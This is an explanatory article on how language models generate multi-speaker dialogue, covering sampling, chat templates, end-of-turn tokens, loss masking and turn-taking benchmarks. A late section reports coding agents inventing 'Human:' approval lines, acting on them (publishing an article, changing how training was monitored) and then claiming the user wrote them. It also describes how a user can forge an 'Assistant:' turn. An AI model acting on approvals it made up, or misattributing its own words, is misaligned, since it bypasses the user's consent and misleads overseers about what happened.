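# How language models write conversations between several speakers

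## How a language model continues a conversation

A language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and gives a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Developers make one by training a neural network on an enormous amount of text, including many conversations between people. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, trained theirs mostly on web pages and books, with some film scripts and chat logs about the Ubuntu operating system. After this training, a model can continue a transcript that somebody else began, and it can write lines for any of the speakers. When the model runs a chat assistant, it can write the user's lines as well as the assistant's.

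Suppose a file has four lines, each starting with a name and a colon. Ruth asks Omar whether he locked the shop. Omar says he thought she had the key. Ruth answers that the key is on his desk. The fourth line contains only the label "Omar:".

A model that receives this file processes all of it, from the first "Ruth" to the last colon, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary (65,536 tokens in the models of Askell and colleagues). Words that could open an excuse or an alarmed reply get most of the probability, and "photosynthesis" gets almost none. The software around the model then draws one token at random, in proportion to these probabilities, and adds it to the end of the file. Suppose it draws "Then". The model computes new probabilities from the longer file, and the software draws again, adding "nobody", then "locked", "it" and a full stop in the same way. Shanahan,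 McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, call this loop autoregressive sampling. Everything that carries over from one step to the next is in the file or can be computed from it.

### One sequence for all the speakers

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), with t running from 1 to n

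Here x₁ is the first token, xₙ the last, and the bar means "given". The chain rule of probability lets one write any distribution over sequences this way, so the formula requires no assumptions about what conversations are like. It has no separate terms for Ruth and Omar. Their names, the colons, the line breaks and the words they speak are all tokens of one sequence, and the same network with the same parameters computes every factor. A language model on its own does not have a separate function for each speaker that receives only what that speaker has seen and heard.

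The model therefore predicts a change of speaker as it predicts any other text, by assigning probabilities to the line break after Omar's sentence and to the name that follows. Any earlier line can also affect what any character says. If the file had opened with a stage direction saying that Omar hid the key, that direction could shift the probabilities of Ruth's words as easily as those of Omar's, although Ruth, as a person in the story, could not have known about it. Training may well teach a model to write her as ignorant of the fact, but the formula still includes the stage direction when the model predicts her words.

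Researchers also use the formula to score text that the model did not write. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, tested how well models predict what a real person said next in a conversation. They took the logarithm of the probability of each token in the person's reply, given the transcript and the reply so far, then averaged these logarithms and reversed the sign. The exponential of the result is the perplexity, which is lower when the model gives the tokens higher probabilities on average. If a reply has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the whole reply has a probability of 1/64 and a perplexity of 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options.

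### Temperature and greedy decoding

The probabilities do not settle which token goes into the file, and the person running the model has some choice in the matter. Before it gives probabilities the model computes a raw score s(w) for each token w. The University of Washington's *Large Language Models* lecture gives the usual conversion, in which a number T, the temperature, controls how evenly the probability spreads:

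P(w) = exp(s(w)/T) / Σ exp(s(w′)/T), where the sum runs over every token w′ in the vocabulary

Take the moment just after "Omar:" and pretend that only three tokens are possible, with invented scores of 2, 1 and 0.

| First word of Omar's line | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Then" | 2 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
| "Oh" | 1 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| "Sorry" | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

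At T = 1 the software draws from the probabilities that the model learned. Lower temperatures favour the most probable token, and higher ones give the others more of a chance. If the software runs the same file twice at T = 1, Omar may well say two different things. Shanahan and colleagues picture the possible continuations as a tree that branches at every token. Many systems also exclude the least probable tokens. In nucleus sampling the software keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a chosen share of the total probability, and draws among those. The Washington lecture shows why this is needed with a sentence about Paris that sampling without a cutoff finishes with "accordion Tuesday gravel".

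Greedy decoding removes the randomness. At every step the software takes the token with the highest score, so Omar's line always begins with "Then". Researchers write this as T = 0, although the formula itself would divide by zero. The resulting line may not be the most probable one overall, because the software chooses one token at a time. Suppose that many words could follow "Then", so that the most likely of them has a probability of only 30%, while "no" follows "Oh" 90% of the time. At T = 1, "Oh no" has a probability of about 22% and the best pair starting with "Then" about 20%, but greedy decoding misses "Oh no" because it has already chosen "Then" as the first word.

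Greedy decoding shows only one of the continuations a model can write, and gives little information about the others. In *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle, 2026), models wrote the user's next message after a maths answer. For one model, the share of sensible follow-ups rose from 0% under greedy decoding to 22% at a temperature of 1.

### Base models and post-trained models

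A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token in existing text. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The resulting model continues documents and has not been trained to help anyone. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) include a story continued by the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's models. Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself, and the story ends with David writing her a lukewarm reference. The researchers argue that the model has to represent what both characters want and believe to produce this ending.

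Developers turn a base model into a post-trained model by training it further, usually on dialogues between a user and an assistant. Marks and colleagues describe this training as adjusting the parameters so that helpful and accurate assistant replies become more probable and harmful or inaccurate ones less probable. The post-trained model runs the same loop as before, reading the whole sequence and giving probabilities for one next token, but the probabilities are different.

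Kang and colleagues compared perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text, across base and post-trained versions of seven openly available models, using conversations from Reddit, chatbot logs and task-oriented dialogues. The base models assigned about the same perplexity to real human replies as to their own, as one would expect of models that have learned how people write. The post-trained models assigned very low perplexity to their own replies and markedly higher perplexity to human ones. Part of this gap could come from differences in the prompts. A base model received only the labelled transcript, ending in the label of the person whose turn it was, while a post-trained model received the transcript inside an instruction to continue as the user. Still, the direction of the gap fits the purpose of post-training, which narrows the range of likely replies towards those that developers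 want from an assistant.

### How a prompt first made an assistant

Developers now usually create an assistant through post-training, but they first got one out of a base model by writing the right opening for the document. This earlier method shows that a chat requires little machinery. Shanahan and colleagues list two steps. In one, developers put the model inside a program that alternates between text from the user and text from the model, and hides the speaker labels from the user. In the other, they supply a dialogue prompt, which sets the scene as in a play and gives some sample conversation for the model to continue.

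Askell and colleagues used a 4,600-word prompt containing fourteen invented conversations between a human and an assistant who was always polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers wrote it without much planning. The team added a new question at the end, and the most probable continuation was another polite, helpful answer. None of the fourteen conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet the models often avoided harmful replies. Apparently the examples established a general manner that carried over to cases they did not cover.

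The amount of sample dialogue in the prompt seems to have made only a small difference. When paid raters compared the largest model's output under the full prompt with its output under a single sample conversation, they chose the short-prompt version 47% of the time. However, these raters may have missed real differences. They also barely distinguished between the two largest models, which the researchers attributed to rushed work and sparse instructions. The researchers did not include a comparison with no prompt because a model without any sample dialogue would be very unlikely to keep to the dialogue format.

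Prompting conditions a model on different text without changing its parameters. Askell and colleagues illustrate how this differs from training with a counting example. A model given the numbers from 1 to 63 will put a very high probability on 64. If the model is instead trained further on that list and then started without a prompt, it will not begin with 64, though it will continue the count once a few numbers are there. Their models could read 8,192 tokens at a time, and the fourteen conversations in the prompt left room for only about 1,500 more. So the researchers trained models to reproduce, without the prompt, the probabilities that the largest model gave with it. This method, which they called context distillation, put the assistant's manner into the parameters, as post-training does today. Raters preferred the prompted version only slightly, in about 53% of comparisons.

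An assistant created by prompting a language model was still a continuation of a document, which could make its answers less useful. In *A Case Study in Engineering a Conversational Programming Assistant's Persona*, Ross, Muller and colleagues (2023) built a programming helper named Socrates by giving a script-like prompt to Codex, an OpenAI model with extra training on computer code. Asked whether it knew how to reverse a string in Python, Socrates might answer "Yes," which is a likely next line in a script but doesn't help a programmer. Adding the words "eager and helpful" to the description of Socrates made a fuller answer more likely.

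### After the answer

Omar has said that nobody locked the shop. Every turn in the file so far has been one line long and the names have alternated, so a line break is likely, then "Ruth", then a colon. The model then gives probabilities for Ruth's reply the same way it did for Omar's. The formula does not distinguish between a story, where the writer wants the model to write Ruth's lines, and a chat, where Ruth is a person at a keyboard waiting for an answer and the model is now writing her half of the conversation.

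Askell and colleagues saw this when they measured how toxic their models' text was. They framed each test as a human asking the assistant to complete a sentence. After completing it, the models also wrote the human's response, typically "Thanks! This looks great!" These cheerful responses lowered the toxicity scores more than did the prompting and distillation that the test was meant to assess. To get meaningful measurements, the researchers had to prevent the models from producing the label "Human:".

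The Socrates system's software stopped generation after each of the assistant's replies. Ross and colleagues explain that the model would otherwise have continued with the user's predicted reply. This precaution is still used with base models. Kang and colleagues stopped generation wherever a new speaker's label appeared and trimmed any output that still ran into later turns.

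## Speaker labels, chat formats and where a turn stops

To stop a model before it writes the user's next line, software must recognise where that line would begin. It relies on speaker labels, the pieces of text that show whose turn follows. In a script, these are names. For chat assistants, the software formats every conversation with a chat template, a fixed set of labels and other markings, before the model reads it.

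### One exchange in three formats

Suppose Ruth asks "Did you lock the shop?" and Omar answers "No, sorry." They keep their names in a plain script, but in the other two formats Ruth is labeled as the user and Omar as the assistant.

| Format | Before the question | Between question and answer | After the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script with names | the name "Ruth" and a colon | a line break, the name "Omar" and a colon | a line break, then any name |
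| Human/Assistant | the word "Human" and a colon | a line break, the word "Assistant" and a colon | a line break, then "Human" and a colon |
| Template with special tokens | a start token, the word "user" and a line break | an end-of-turn token, a line break, a start token, the word "assistant" and a line break | an end-of-turn token |

Marks and colleagues say the second format is standard at Anthropic. Qwen, a family of openly available models from Alibaba, uses the third.

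A script can have any number of speakers, but its labels are ordinary text, and other text can look just like them. If the second line of Omar's answer is "Alarm: off", a program that looks for a word and a colon will treat Alarm as a new speaker. The Human/Assistant format avoids some of this confusion because the software looks for only two labels. Post-training can also tie a particular way of answering to the word "Assistant". However, a user can forge a turn by starting a new line with "Assistant:" and making up a reply. The software may keep a record of who sent what, but the model receives only the text, where the forged label is identical to the one the software writes.

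One way around this problem is to use special tokens, which are entries in the model's vocabulary with their own numbers. OpenAI's documentation for gpt-oss, a pair of openly available models, lists the token that opens a message as number 200006. If a user types the characters that stand for this token, the software can split them into ordinary tokens, so that typed text never produces number 200006. The model can then distinguish a new turn from text that looks like one.

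The gpt-oss template, which OpenAI calls harmony, has five roles. Besides user and assistant messages, there are system messages with basic settings such as the date, developer messages with instructions from whoever built the product, and tool messages with the output of programs the model has called, such as a weather service. If instructions conflict, their priority depends on the role of the message they appear in, with system first, then developer, user, assistant and tool. Assistant messages carry a second label, the channel. The final channel is for text the user should see, the analysis channel holds the model's reasoning, and the commentary channel is mostly for calls to tools.

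In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks what 2 + 2 is. The software writes out this message and the beginning of the next header, up to the word "assistant", and the model writes everything after that. It opens the analysis channel, writes that this is simple arithmetic and closes the message. Then it writes a second assistant header, for the final channel, and gives the answer. The model has written some of the speaker labels itself, and the assistant's one turn contains two messages. Before the user's next question, the software removes the reasoning, so when the model later reads the conversation, the assistant's turn contains only the answer.

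### Two ways to end a turn

An end-of-turn token is a special token that the model produces to close a turn. At every step, the model assigns it a probability, as it does every other token. That probability might be 5% after "No" and perhaps 90% after "No, sorry." The model can keep generating text past this token, so the software has to detect it and stop asking for more. OpenAI's Harmony format has separate tokens for the end of a message, the end of the whole reply and a call to a tool. OpenAI tells developers to halt generation at the end of a reply or at a tool call, but not at the end of a message, since the model may still have another message to write. When the software stores a finished reply, it replaces the end-of-reply token with the end-of-message token.

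A stop sequence is a string that the software watches for in the output, such as a line break followed by "Ruth:". It works with any model, including a base model that has never seen a chat template. The string may span several tokens, so the software has to check the text generated so far rather than just the latest token, and it normally deletes the string before anyone sees it. A stop sequence takes effect later than an end-of-turn token, which the model produces when it predicts that the turn is over, because the string appears only once the model has started another speaker's turn.

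Without either of these, the screen shows Omar's apology, then Ruth's name and an angry reply that the real Ruth never typed, then another apology, and so on until the output reaches its maximum length. The same thing happens if the stop sequence doesn't match exactly, because software set to stop at "Ruth:" won't stop at "RUTH:". A stop sequence can also match text that doesn't start a new turn. If the stop sequence is "Human:", an answer about how chat transcripts work may break off where the assistant was about to write "Human:" as an example.

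Problems with the end-of-turn token cause other visible errors in the reply. If the model produces the token but the software fails to stop there, the model goes on to write the next header and an invented question. The header's role name then appears as a stray "user" before the question, because software usually hides special tokens but shows ordinary words. If the model gives the end-of-turn token too little probability, it keeps adding to an answer that was already complete.

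Sometimes the markings appear on the user's screen. Developers discussed this problem in *Harmony Response Format sometimes outputted when using gpt-oss-120b as an Agent*, a thread on the forum of LangChain, a toolkit for building programs around language models. One of them blamed the model and suggested reproducing the problem with a different toolkit. That would be a sensible test, because a user cannot tell from the screen whether the model wrote a malformed message or the software misread a correct one.

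### Which tokens count in training

A model learns when to produce an end-of-turn token during post-training, when it reads finished conversations and computes a probability for each token that actually came next. The loss for a token is the negative logarithm of this probability. It is zero if the model was certain of the right token and grows as the probability falls. Training reduces the total loss, but developers usually count only the assistant's tokens. This is loss masking, and *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025) gives a typical formula, slightly simplified here:

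L = −Σ mₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The mask mₜ is 1 for tokens the assistant wrote, including its reasoning and tool calls, and 0 for tokens from the user or from tool outputs. In the exchange between Ruth and Omar, suppose the model assigns probabilities of 25%, 50%, 10% and 80% to the four tokens of "No, sorry." and 90% to the end-of-turn token after them.

| Part of the training text | Mask | Added to the loss |
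|---|---|---|
| Header of the user's turn | 0 | 0 |
| "Did you lock the shop?" | 0 | 0 |
| End-of-turn token after the question | 0 | 0 |
| Header of the assistant's turn | 0 | 0 |
| "No, sorry." | 1 | 4.61 |
| End-of-turn token after the answer | 1 | 0.11 |

The mask leaves Ruth's question out of the loss, so the loss doesn't reward the model for predicting it better. Without the mask, if the model had given the word "lock" a probability of 1%, that word alone would have added 4.61 to the loss, as much as Omar's whole sentence.

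Training can still change how the model processes Ruth's question, because the probability of "No" depends on what the network computes from her words. The loss on Omar's answer falls if the network extracts more useful information from them. *Stranger, Fan, or Peer?* (2026) also uses masking to train models on dialogues between people with short biographies. The biographies and earlier turns remain available as context but are not prediction targets. A model can therefore process thousands of user turns in post-training without being trained to write one. It may still be able to write them, because its base-model training included every token in the loss, whoever was speaking.

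The last row of the table is easy to get wrong. If a developer masks the end-of-turn token along with the headers, the token still appears in the model's input after every answer, but the model is never trained to produce it.

Developers differ in how many of the assistant's turns they train a model to produce. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two versions of one model. The developers trained the version that answers directly to produce every assistant turn. They trained the version that reasons before it answers to produce only the last assistant turn and its reasoning, with the earlier turns as context. To get more training out of long conversations, they made as many as five examples from each one, each with a different assistant turn as the target.

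The same rule applies in reinforcement learning, where the model attempts a task and training makes the successful attempts more likely. An attempt may include pages of search results that the software inserted. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, warns that if these tokens count, the model learns to imitate the search engine, although it had no control over what the search returned. The guide recommends building the mask piece by piece as the attempt unfolds, and checking automatically that the mask is as long as the text and that at least one token counts.

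Developers can also reverse the mask to train a user simulator, a model that writes the lines of a human user. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) did this with real conversations between people and chatbots, in the Qwen template. Only the user's words and the end-of-turn tokens that followed them counted toward the training loss. Every conversation ended with a user turn made up of a special token for leaving, so that the simulator could learn when to end the conversation.

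### Training with and without the user's words

A model trained to predict the user's words as well as the assistant's might understand requests better, so masking may not make the best assistant. Several groups have tested this, mostly with collections of single instructions and responses. Huerta-Enochian and Ko, in *Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2024), multiplied the loss on the instruction by a weight. They tried ten values from 0, which is ordinary masking, to 1, which counts every token equally, on two generations of Meta's LLaMA models with 7 billion parameters. According to a later summary by Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025), a weight above zero helped when the training responses were short and made little difference when they were long.

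In *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained one set of models on responses alone and another on both instructions and responses, excluding template tokens from both parts. Their main experiments used the base model LLaMA-2-7B, seven training datasets and 21 benchmarks. Eighteen of the benchmarks were conventional tests of knowledge, reasoning and similar abilities. On the other three, a language model judged free-form answers.

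The largest relative gains were on AlpacaEval 1.0, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answer to that of an older OpenAI model. When the instructions counted, the share of wins roughly doubled from a very low base, rising from 4.4% to 9.8% with one set of 13,533 examples and from 5.1% to 10.1% with another set of the same size. With LIMA, a carefully chosen set of 1,030 examples, the share hardly changed, at 33.1% with masking and 32.9% without.

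Counting the instructions raised average scores on the eighteen conventional tests for all seven sets of data, by between 0.5 and 2.5 points. But only one of the seven models trained on instructions scored higher than the base model's 49.3, so counting the instructions mostly limited the damage that the extra training did to existing abilities.

Shi and colleagues found that the method helped most when instructions were long and responses short, or when there were few examples. They think models in these conditions start to memorise the responses, and that having to predict the instructions as well limits this. Their measurements fit this explanation. The model trained on everything had a higher loss than the model trained with masking on the LIMA responses, which both had seen in training (1.45 versus 1.37), but a lower loss on responses from another collection (1.17 versus 1.32). They do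 not recommend their method as a general replacement for masking.

Chatterjee and colleagues treated the choice as a matter of degree, giving instructions and responses separate weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. They tested 35 usable combinations of weights on each of fifteen pairings of a base model with a dataset (five models and three datasets), training 525 models in all. Averaged over five benchmarks, ordinary masking was not the best setting for any pairing, and equal full weights were best for one. The best setting beat masking by 6.55% on average.

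This average probably makes the case against masking look stronger than it is. The researchers compared one fixed setting with the best of the 35 they tried, as judged on the same benchmarks, and a setting chosen this way will usually come out ahead partly by luck. The gains were also uneven, below 5% in nine of the fifteen pairings but 20% for one model. On individual benchmarks, ignoring the instruction was the best choice in 32 of 75 cases, usually with less than full weight on the response.

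A smaller comparison found a difference in the same direction as these studies. In *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025), researchers trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 30,000 synthetic examples. Its average score was 39.4 when the instructions counted toward the training loss and 38.7 when they did not. Excluding English and French, the averages were 31.8 and 29.7. These differences are small and come from a single pair of training runs.

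Chatterjee and colleagues also found that, in many cases, training a base model only on the instructions, with no weight on the responses, made it better at following instructions. Learning to write the user's part can improve the assistant's part because the same parameters produce both. However, these benchmarks all grade answers, so they do not measure how well a model would write the user's turn. Later experiments on that question used models already trained as assistants.

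### When a line appears under the wrong speaker

Even a correct label does not guarantee that the right speaker's words will follow it. When Shekkizhar and colleagues asked models to write under the user's label, some of the output continued the assistant's answer. Since the beginning of 2026, people who use AI models to write and run code have reported that models also wrote user turns without being asked, and some of these models acted on those turns.

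*The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code* (Dwyer, 2026) describes two cases involving Anthropic's coding assistant. In the first, Dwyer asked for the five worst errors in an article he was writing. The assistant listed five typos, and then a message appeared saying that they were intentional and that it should publish the article, which it did. When Dwyer asked about this, the assistant replied that the message was his. In the second, the assistant failed to finish a search for cheap flights and asked whether to run it again. A reply appeared in the user's voice, saying that this was enough and that he would check the missing routes himself. Dwyer had switched off the permission requests that normally come before risky actions, so nothing stopped the assistant from acting on the first message.

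Young and a colleague reported similar behaviour on the forum LessWrong. They had left Claude Code running to monitor the training of other models. Between checks it wrote itself messages that began with "Human:", some of which told it to change how it was monitoring, and it complied. They saw this with both Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Another user replied with a transcript in which the assistant asked whether to save some changes. Next came a notice that a background task was complete, then a line that approved the changes and added a new instruction. The assistant started work and stopped only when the user interrupted to say he had not typed that line.

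*Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript* is a May 2026 post on the forum for Cursor, a code editor that can run models from several companies. According to the post, the assistant offered a choice of options, and then a line appeared with the heading "Human:", a date and time, and a reply choosing option B. The assistant continued as though the user had made that choice.

An assistant that has written an approval in the user's style may later insist that the user wrote it, because only the text carries over from one step to the next. The conversation now contains an approval, perhaps under a label that the model associates with users, and the most likely continuation is to act on it. If someone then asks who wrote the line, the model has only the same text to go by.

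How the lines get there is less clear. The software might attach the user's label to text the user didn't write, such as the model's reasoning or a notice from a background task. In that case the model would be reading its input correctly. Or the model might write the line as ordinary text within the assistant's turn. Software that ends a turn only at special tokens would not stop there, because the word "Human" and a colon are ordinary tokens.

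Dwyer at first blamed the software. When he collected further cases in *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026), he added that several readers doubted this because people had seen similar behaviour in other products, including the ChatGPT website. Some had noticed it mainly in conversations close to the maximum length the model can read. In the replies to Young, one person suspected that Anthropic had trained the model to predict users, and another thought the model had garbled the special tokens that separate the turns. Neither offered evidence. Checking whether an invented line was inside the assistant's turn or had its own user header would require the raw sequence of tokens, which screenshots do not show.

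These are all reports from individual users, and they do not show how often the problem occurs. Anthropic has nevertheless changed Claude Code's notices about background tasks to state that no human has written anything, so that the model does not act on an approval it made up.

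## Who speaks next and how long a turn lasts

When a model invents a "Human:" line, it predicts both that the user speaks next and what the user says. In a plain script, a model predicts the next speaker at the end of every turn.

Suppose Ruth and Omar are closing the shop with a third colleague, Mei. Ruth asks whether anyone locked the door, and Omar answers, "I thought somebody else had." The table shows what a model might write next, and what it might write if Omar adds, "Mei, where's the key?" The probabilities are invented.

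| Next in the file | After "I thought somebody else had." | After "Mei, where's the key?" |
|---|---|---|
| More words from Omar | 30% | 5% |
| A line break and "Ruth:" | 40% | 6% |
| A line break and "Mei:" | 25% | 88% |
| A line break and any other label | 5% | 1% |

Before Omar names anyone, the line break that ends his turn has a probability of 70%. Mei's label then has a probability of about 36%, so the chance that his turn ends there and Mei speaks next is 25%. After he asks Mei a question by name, the line break has a probability of 95%, and her label then has a probability of about 93%. Naming Mei therefore makes it more likely both that Omar has finished and that she speaks next. Ruth's label still has a small probability, so she would answer the question meant for Mei in about six runs out of a hundred.

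Ruth starts ahead of Mei in the middle column because she spoke just before Omar. *MPCEval* (2026), a benchmark for computer-generated group conversations, uses both cues, whether someone has just addressed a person by name and how recently that person last spoke, among other measures of whether a predicted speaker makes sense.

### The rules of human turn-taking

The standard account of how people manage this comes from Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson (1974), in *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation*, who worked from tape recordings of natural talk. They observed that speakers build turns from units such as a sentence, a phrase or a single word, and that listeners can tell roughly where a unit will end. Whenever a unit could be complete, the following rules apply in order:

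- If the speaker has selected someone, for instance by asking that person a question, that person has the right and the duty to speak.
- Otherwise anyone else may start, and whoever starts first gets the turn.
- If nobody starts, the speaker may go on, and the rules apply again at the end of the next unit.

The rules don't favour anyone, but Sacks and colleagues noticed that the person who spoke just before the current speaker often speaks next. This makes no difference between two people, but it can leave someone out when there are three. People in larger groups are also under pressure to take shorter turns, because a listener who wants to speak has to start at the first opportunity or risk losing the chance to someone else. With four people, the conversation can split in two. In one of the recordings, two people discuss a hearing aid while the others discuss whether a salami has dried out.

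A transcript best preserves a speaker's choice of who talks next when the speaker makes that choice in words, as Omar does with Mei's name, but speakers often don't. *An LLM Benchmark for Addressee Recognition in Multi-modal Multi-party Dialogue* (2025) found an explicit addressee in only about 20% of turns in the annotated part of a collection of three-person conversations. Speakers can also choose someone with a glance, which an ordinary transcript leaves out.

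Conversation analysts mark overlaps and time the pauses, but a film script or chat log usually has neither. Without them, a transcript shows which listener took the turn, but not who else tried or who started first. It also doesn't show whether the others had a chance to come in before the same speaker went on. Even the split conversation about the hearing aid and the salami, which Sacks and colleagues printed in two columns, would have to become a single sequence of tokens before a language model could read it.

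In a plain script, two different kinds of silence look like the same line break. After a question to a particular person, the silence is treated as that person's, since they are expected to answer. If the speaker hasn't chosen anyone to speak next, the silence may grow into a lapse in the conversation, and one lapse in the recordings lasted 90 seconds.

People in conversation also face time pressure that a model reading a transcript does not. According to *Triadic Multi-party Voice Activity Projection for Turn-taking in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2025), the gap between speakers is typically 100 to 300 milliseconds, but producing an utterance takes 600 to 1,500 milliseconds. Listeners must therefore start preparing a reply before the speaker finishes.

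### Predicting the end of a turn

*TurnGPT* (Ekstedt and Skantze, 2020) tested how much a language model could learn about turn-taking from words alone. The researchers further trained small versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on eight collections of two-person dialogue. They began every turn with a special token for its speaker. After any word, they took the higher of the two speaker tokens' probabilities as the probability that the turn could end there.

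The researchers removed punctuation and capital letters, which speech does not have. They also deleted isolated sounds such as "mm" and "mhm" from the recorded conversations, dropped remarks that fell entirely within the other person's speech, and ignored the remaining overlap. The model therefore learned from orderly exchanges, even where the original conversation was messier.

Turns in the telephone conversations averaged 28 words, so a program that never predicted the end of a turn would be right more than 95% of the time. The researchers therefore used balanced accuracy, which averages the success rate on actual endings with the success rate everywhere else. That program would score 0.5 on this measure. The table compares TurnGPT with two simpler methods, all trained on the full set of dialogues.

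| Test conversations | Pairs of word classes | Older neural network (LSTM) | TurnGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an automated assistant | 0.750 | 0.869 | 0.913 |
| Written, social | 0.732 | 0.830 | 0.905 |
| Spoken, between two people | 0.675 | 0.748 | 0.823 |

These scores are slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the cut-off for predicting an ending that gave each method its best result on the test data. But they did this for all three methods, and TurnGPT was clearly ahead on each kind of conversation. In an invented example that suggests why, a speaker begins a turn with "yesterday" and later answers the question "when will you meet again" with "tomorrow". The older network gave a fairly high probability of an ending after both words, whereas TurnGPT distinguished the complete answer from the unfinished sentence. TurnGPT also did worse without the preceding turns.

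### Choosing among three or more people

In a two-person conversation, when one person's turn ends, the other speaks next. *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction* (Fukuda, Kano and colleagues, 2026) tested models on four-person meetings from the AMI Meeting Corpus, in which participants play members of a design team. After each of 4,051 utterances, a model had to predict who would speak next. The answer could be the current speaker, or several people if the model was uncertain.

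The models were not much better than a fixed guess at predicting whether the speaker would change. Always predicting a change was right 63.7% of the time. Qwen3-14B, using only text, reached 66.4%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also used audio and video, reached 68.3%. TurnGPT scored higher because its task was easier: it predicted after every word, including many in mid-phrase, where hardly anyone would stop. Fukuda and colleagues tested their models only at the ends of utterances, where the speaker could plausibly either stop or go on.

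When the speaker changed, the researchers scored predictions of the next speaker using F1, which combines the share of predicted speakers who were correct with the share of actual next speakers who were predicted. Random guessing scored 25.0, the best of four conventional classifiers 40.3, Gemini 47.7 and Qwen3-14B 51.1. Without the earlier conversation, Qwen's score fell to 36.9. Its predictions of the next speaker kept improving when given up to 40 previous utterances, but its predictions of whether the speaker would change stopped improving after five.

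When the researchers added a label telling Qwen where the current speaker was looking, its F1 score rose from 51.1 to 67.7, which shows how much the words leave out. Gemini already had the video but apparently made little use of people's gaze. In a smaller test on two meetings, removing both sound and picture didn't hurt Gemini's choice of the next speaker.

Twelve people did the same task on these two meetings, watching a video that paused after each utterance. They predicted changes of speaker more accurately than the models (75.0%, against 69.8% for Gemini). Their F1 score for predicting the next speaker was 60.1, slightly above Gemini's 57.7 but below Qwen's. Qwen's higher score doesn't make it a better judge of a live meeting, because none of the twelve was a native English speaker and they had to remember earlier remarks that the model could read in full.

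OpenAI's GPT-4o did much worse in an older study, *An LLM Benchmark for Addressee Recognition in Multi-modal Multi-party Dialogue*. It picked the next speaker in three-person conversations with 46.0% accuracy, below the 50% expected from choosing at random between the two listeners. Fukuda and colleagues point out that these conversations were in Japanese and had no set goal, and that the model saw only five utterances of context. Any of these differences, or the older model, could explain the gap.

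### How much the words matter

Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *TIDES*, recorded 12 student project teams of three to five members in Korea over a semester, collecting 75,971 utterances. The researchers trained Gemma-3-12B, an openly available Google model, on nine of the teams and tested it on two others, giving it the previous five turns each time. The next speaker could be the same as the current one.

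| Method | Correct next speaker |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 30.2% |
| Most frequent follower of the current speaker | 50.8% |
| Gemma without further training | 43.6% |
| GPT-5.4 without further training | 62.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 without further training | 63.3% |
| Gemma trained on speakers and words | 64.5% |
| Gemma trained on speakers, roles and team stage, without words | 65.7% |

The last row is surprising because Gemma did at least as well without any of the words as with them. It still had the order of speakers, each person's role in the team and how far the team had developed. The difference of about one point comes from single training runs, so it is weak evidence that the words hurt performance. Lee and colleagues suggest that Gemma learned project vocabulary that didn't help with a new team. Another possible reason is that a name or a direct question can show who speaks next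 in a particular turn, but adds little to the average if most turns contain neither.

Habits of turn-taking also differ between groups. Gemma's accuracy was 57.8% in meetings that the students placed in their team's forming stage and 70.3% in those they placed in its performing stage. To see whether the patterns carried over to other groups, the researchers trained a Llama model on the student meetings and tested it on the AMI meetings. It got 35.3% or 40.0% right, depending on how they had divided the utterances. For comparison, they cite Hilgert and Niehues, who measured 34.9% for a Llama model without extra training and 47.9% for one trained partly on AMI itself.

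The table shows how well models choose the next speaker from a list. Lee and colleagues also had them write the next turn in 100 conversations, including the speaker label. Opus 4.6 used the right label 62% of the time, close to its score in the table. Gemma without further training was right only 14% of the time, and in longer continuations it wrote hundreds of invalid speaker labels. A model that can pick a plausible next speaker from a list may therefore still not write that speaker's label when it continues the transcript.

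Training on the meetings raised Gemma's rate of correct labels to 49% but did not make the dialogue more convincing. In 407 comparisons, human judges preferred the untrained version 21.1% of the time and the trained version 9.3%, and called the rest ties. The judges were outsiders, so they may have marked the trained model down for sounding like a team whose project they didn't know.

### A turn-boundary direction in a speech model

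These experiments measure what a model writes or chooses. *LATENT-IM* (Avsian, Dokme and colleagues, 2026) instead examined the activations of speech models, which are language models that process recorded speech as well as text. Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes each token. The study's main data came from MapTask, a collection of recorded conversations in which one person describes a route and another, whose map is slightly different, tries to draw it.

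For each turn, the researchers averaged the activations over all its tokens and noted whether the other person spoke next. They then took the average for turns followed by a change of speaker and subtracted the average for turns after which the same person continued. The difference is a direction in activation space, and the further a turn's activations lie along it, the more likely the other person is to speak next.

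The direction reached an AUROC of 0.95 on turns that were not used to fit it. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen turn after which the speaker changed scores higher than a randomly chosen turn after which the speaker went on, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A detector that used only pauses scored 0.932, but it had to wait for the silence. The researchers fitted the direction to averages over whole turns, so the result is stronger evidence that activations differ between finished and unfinished turns than that activations can be used to predict an ending several words ahead.

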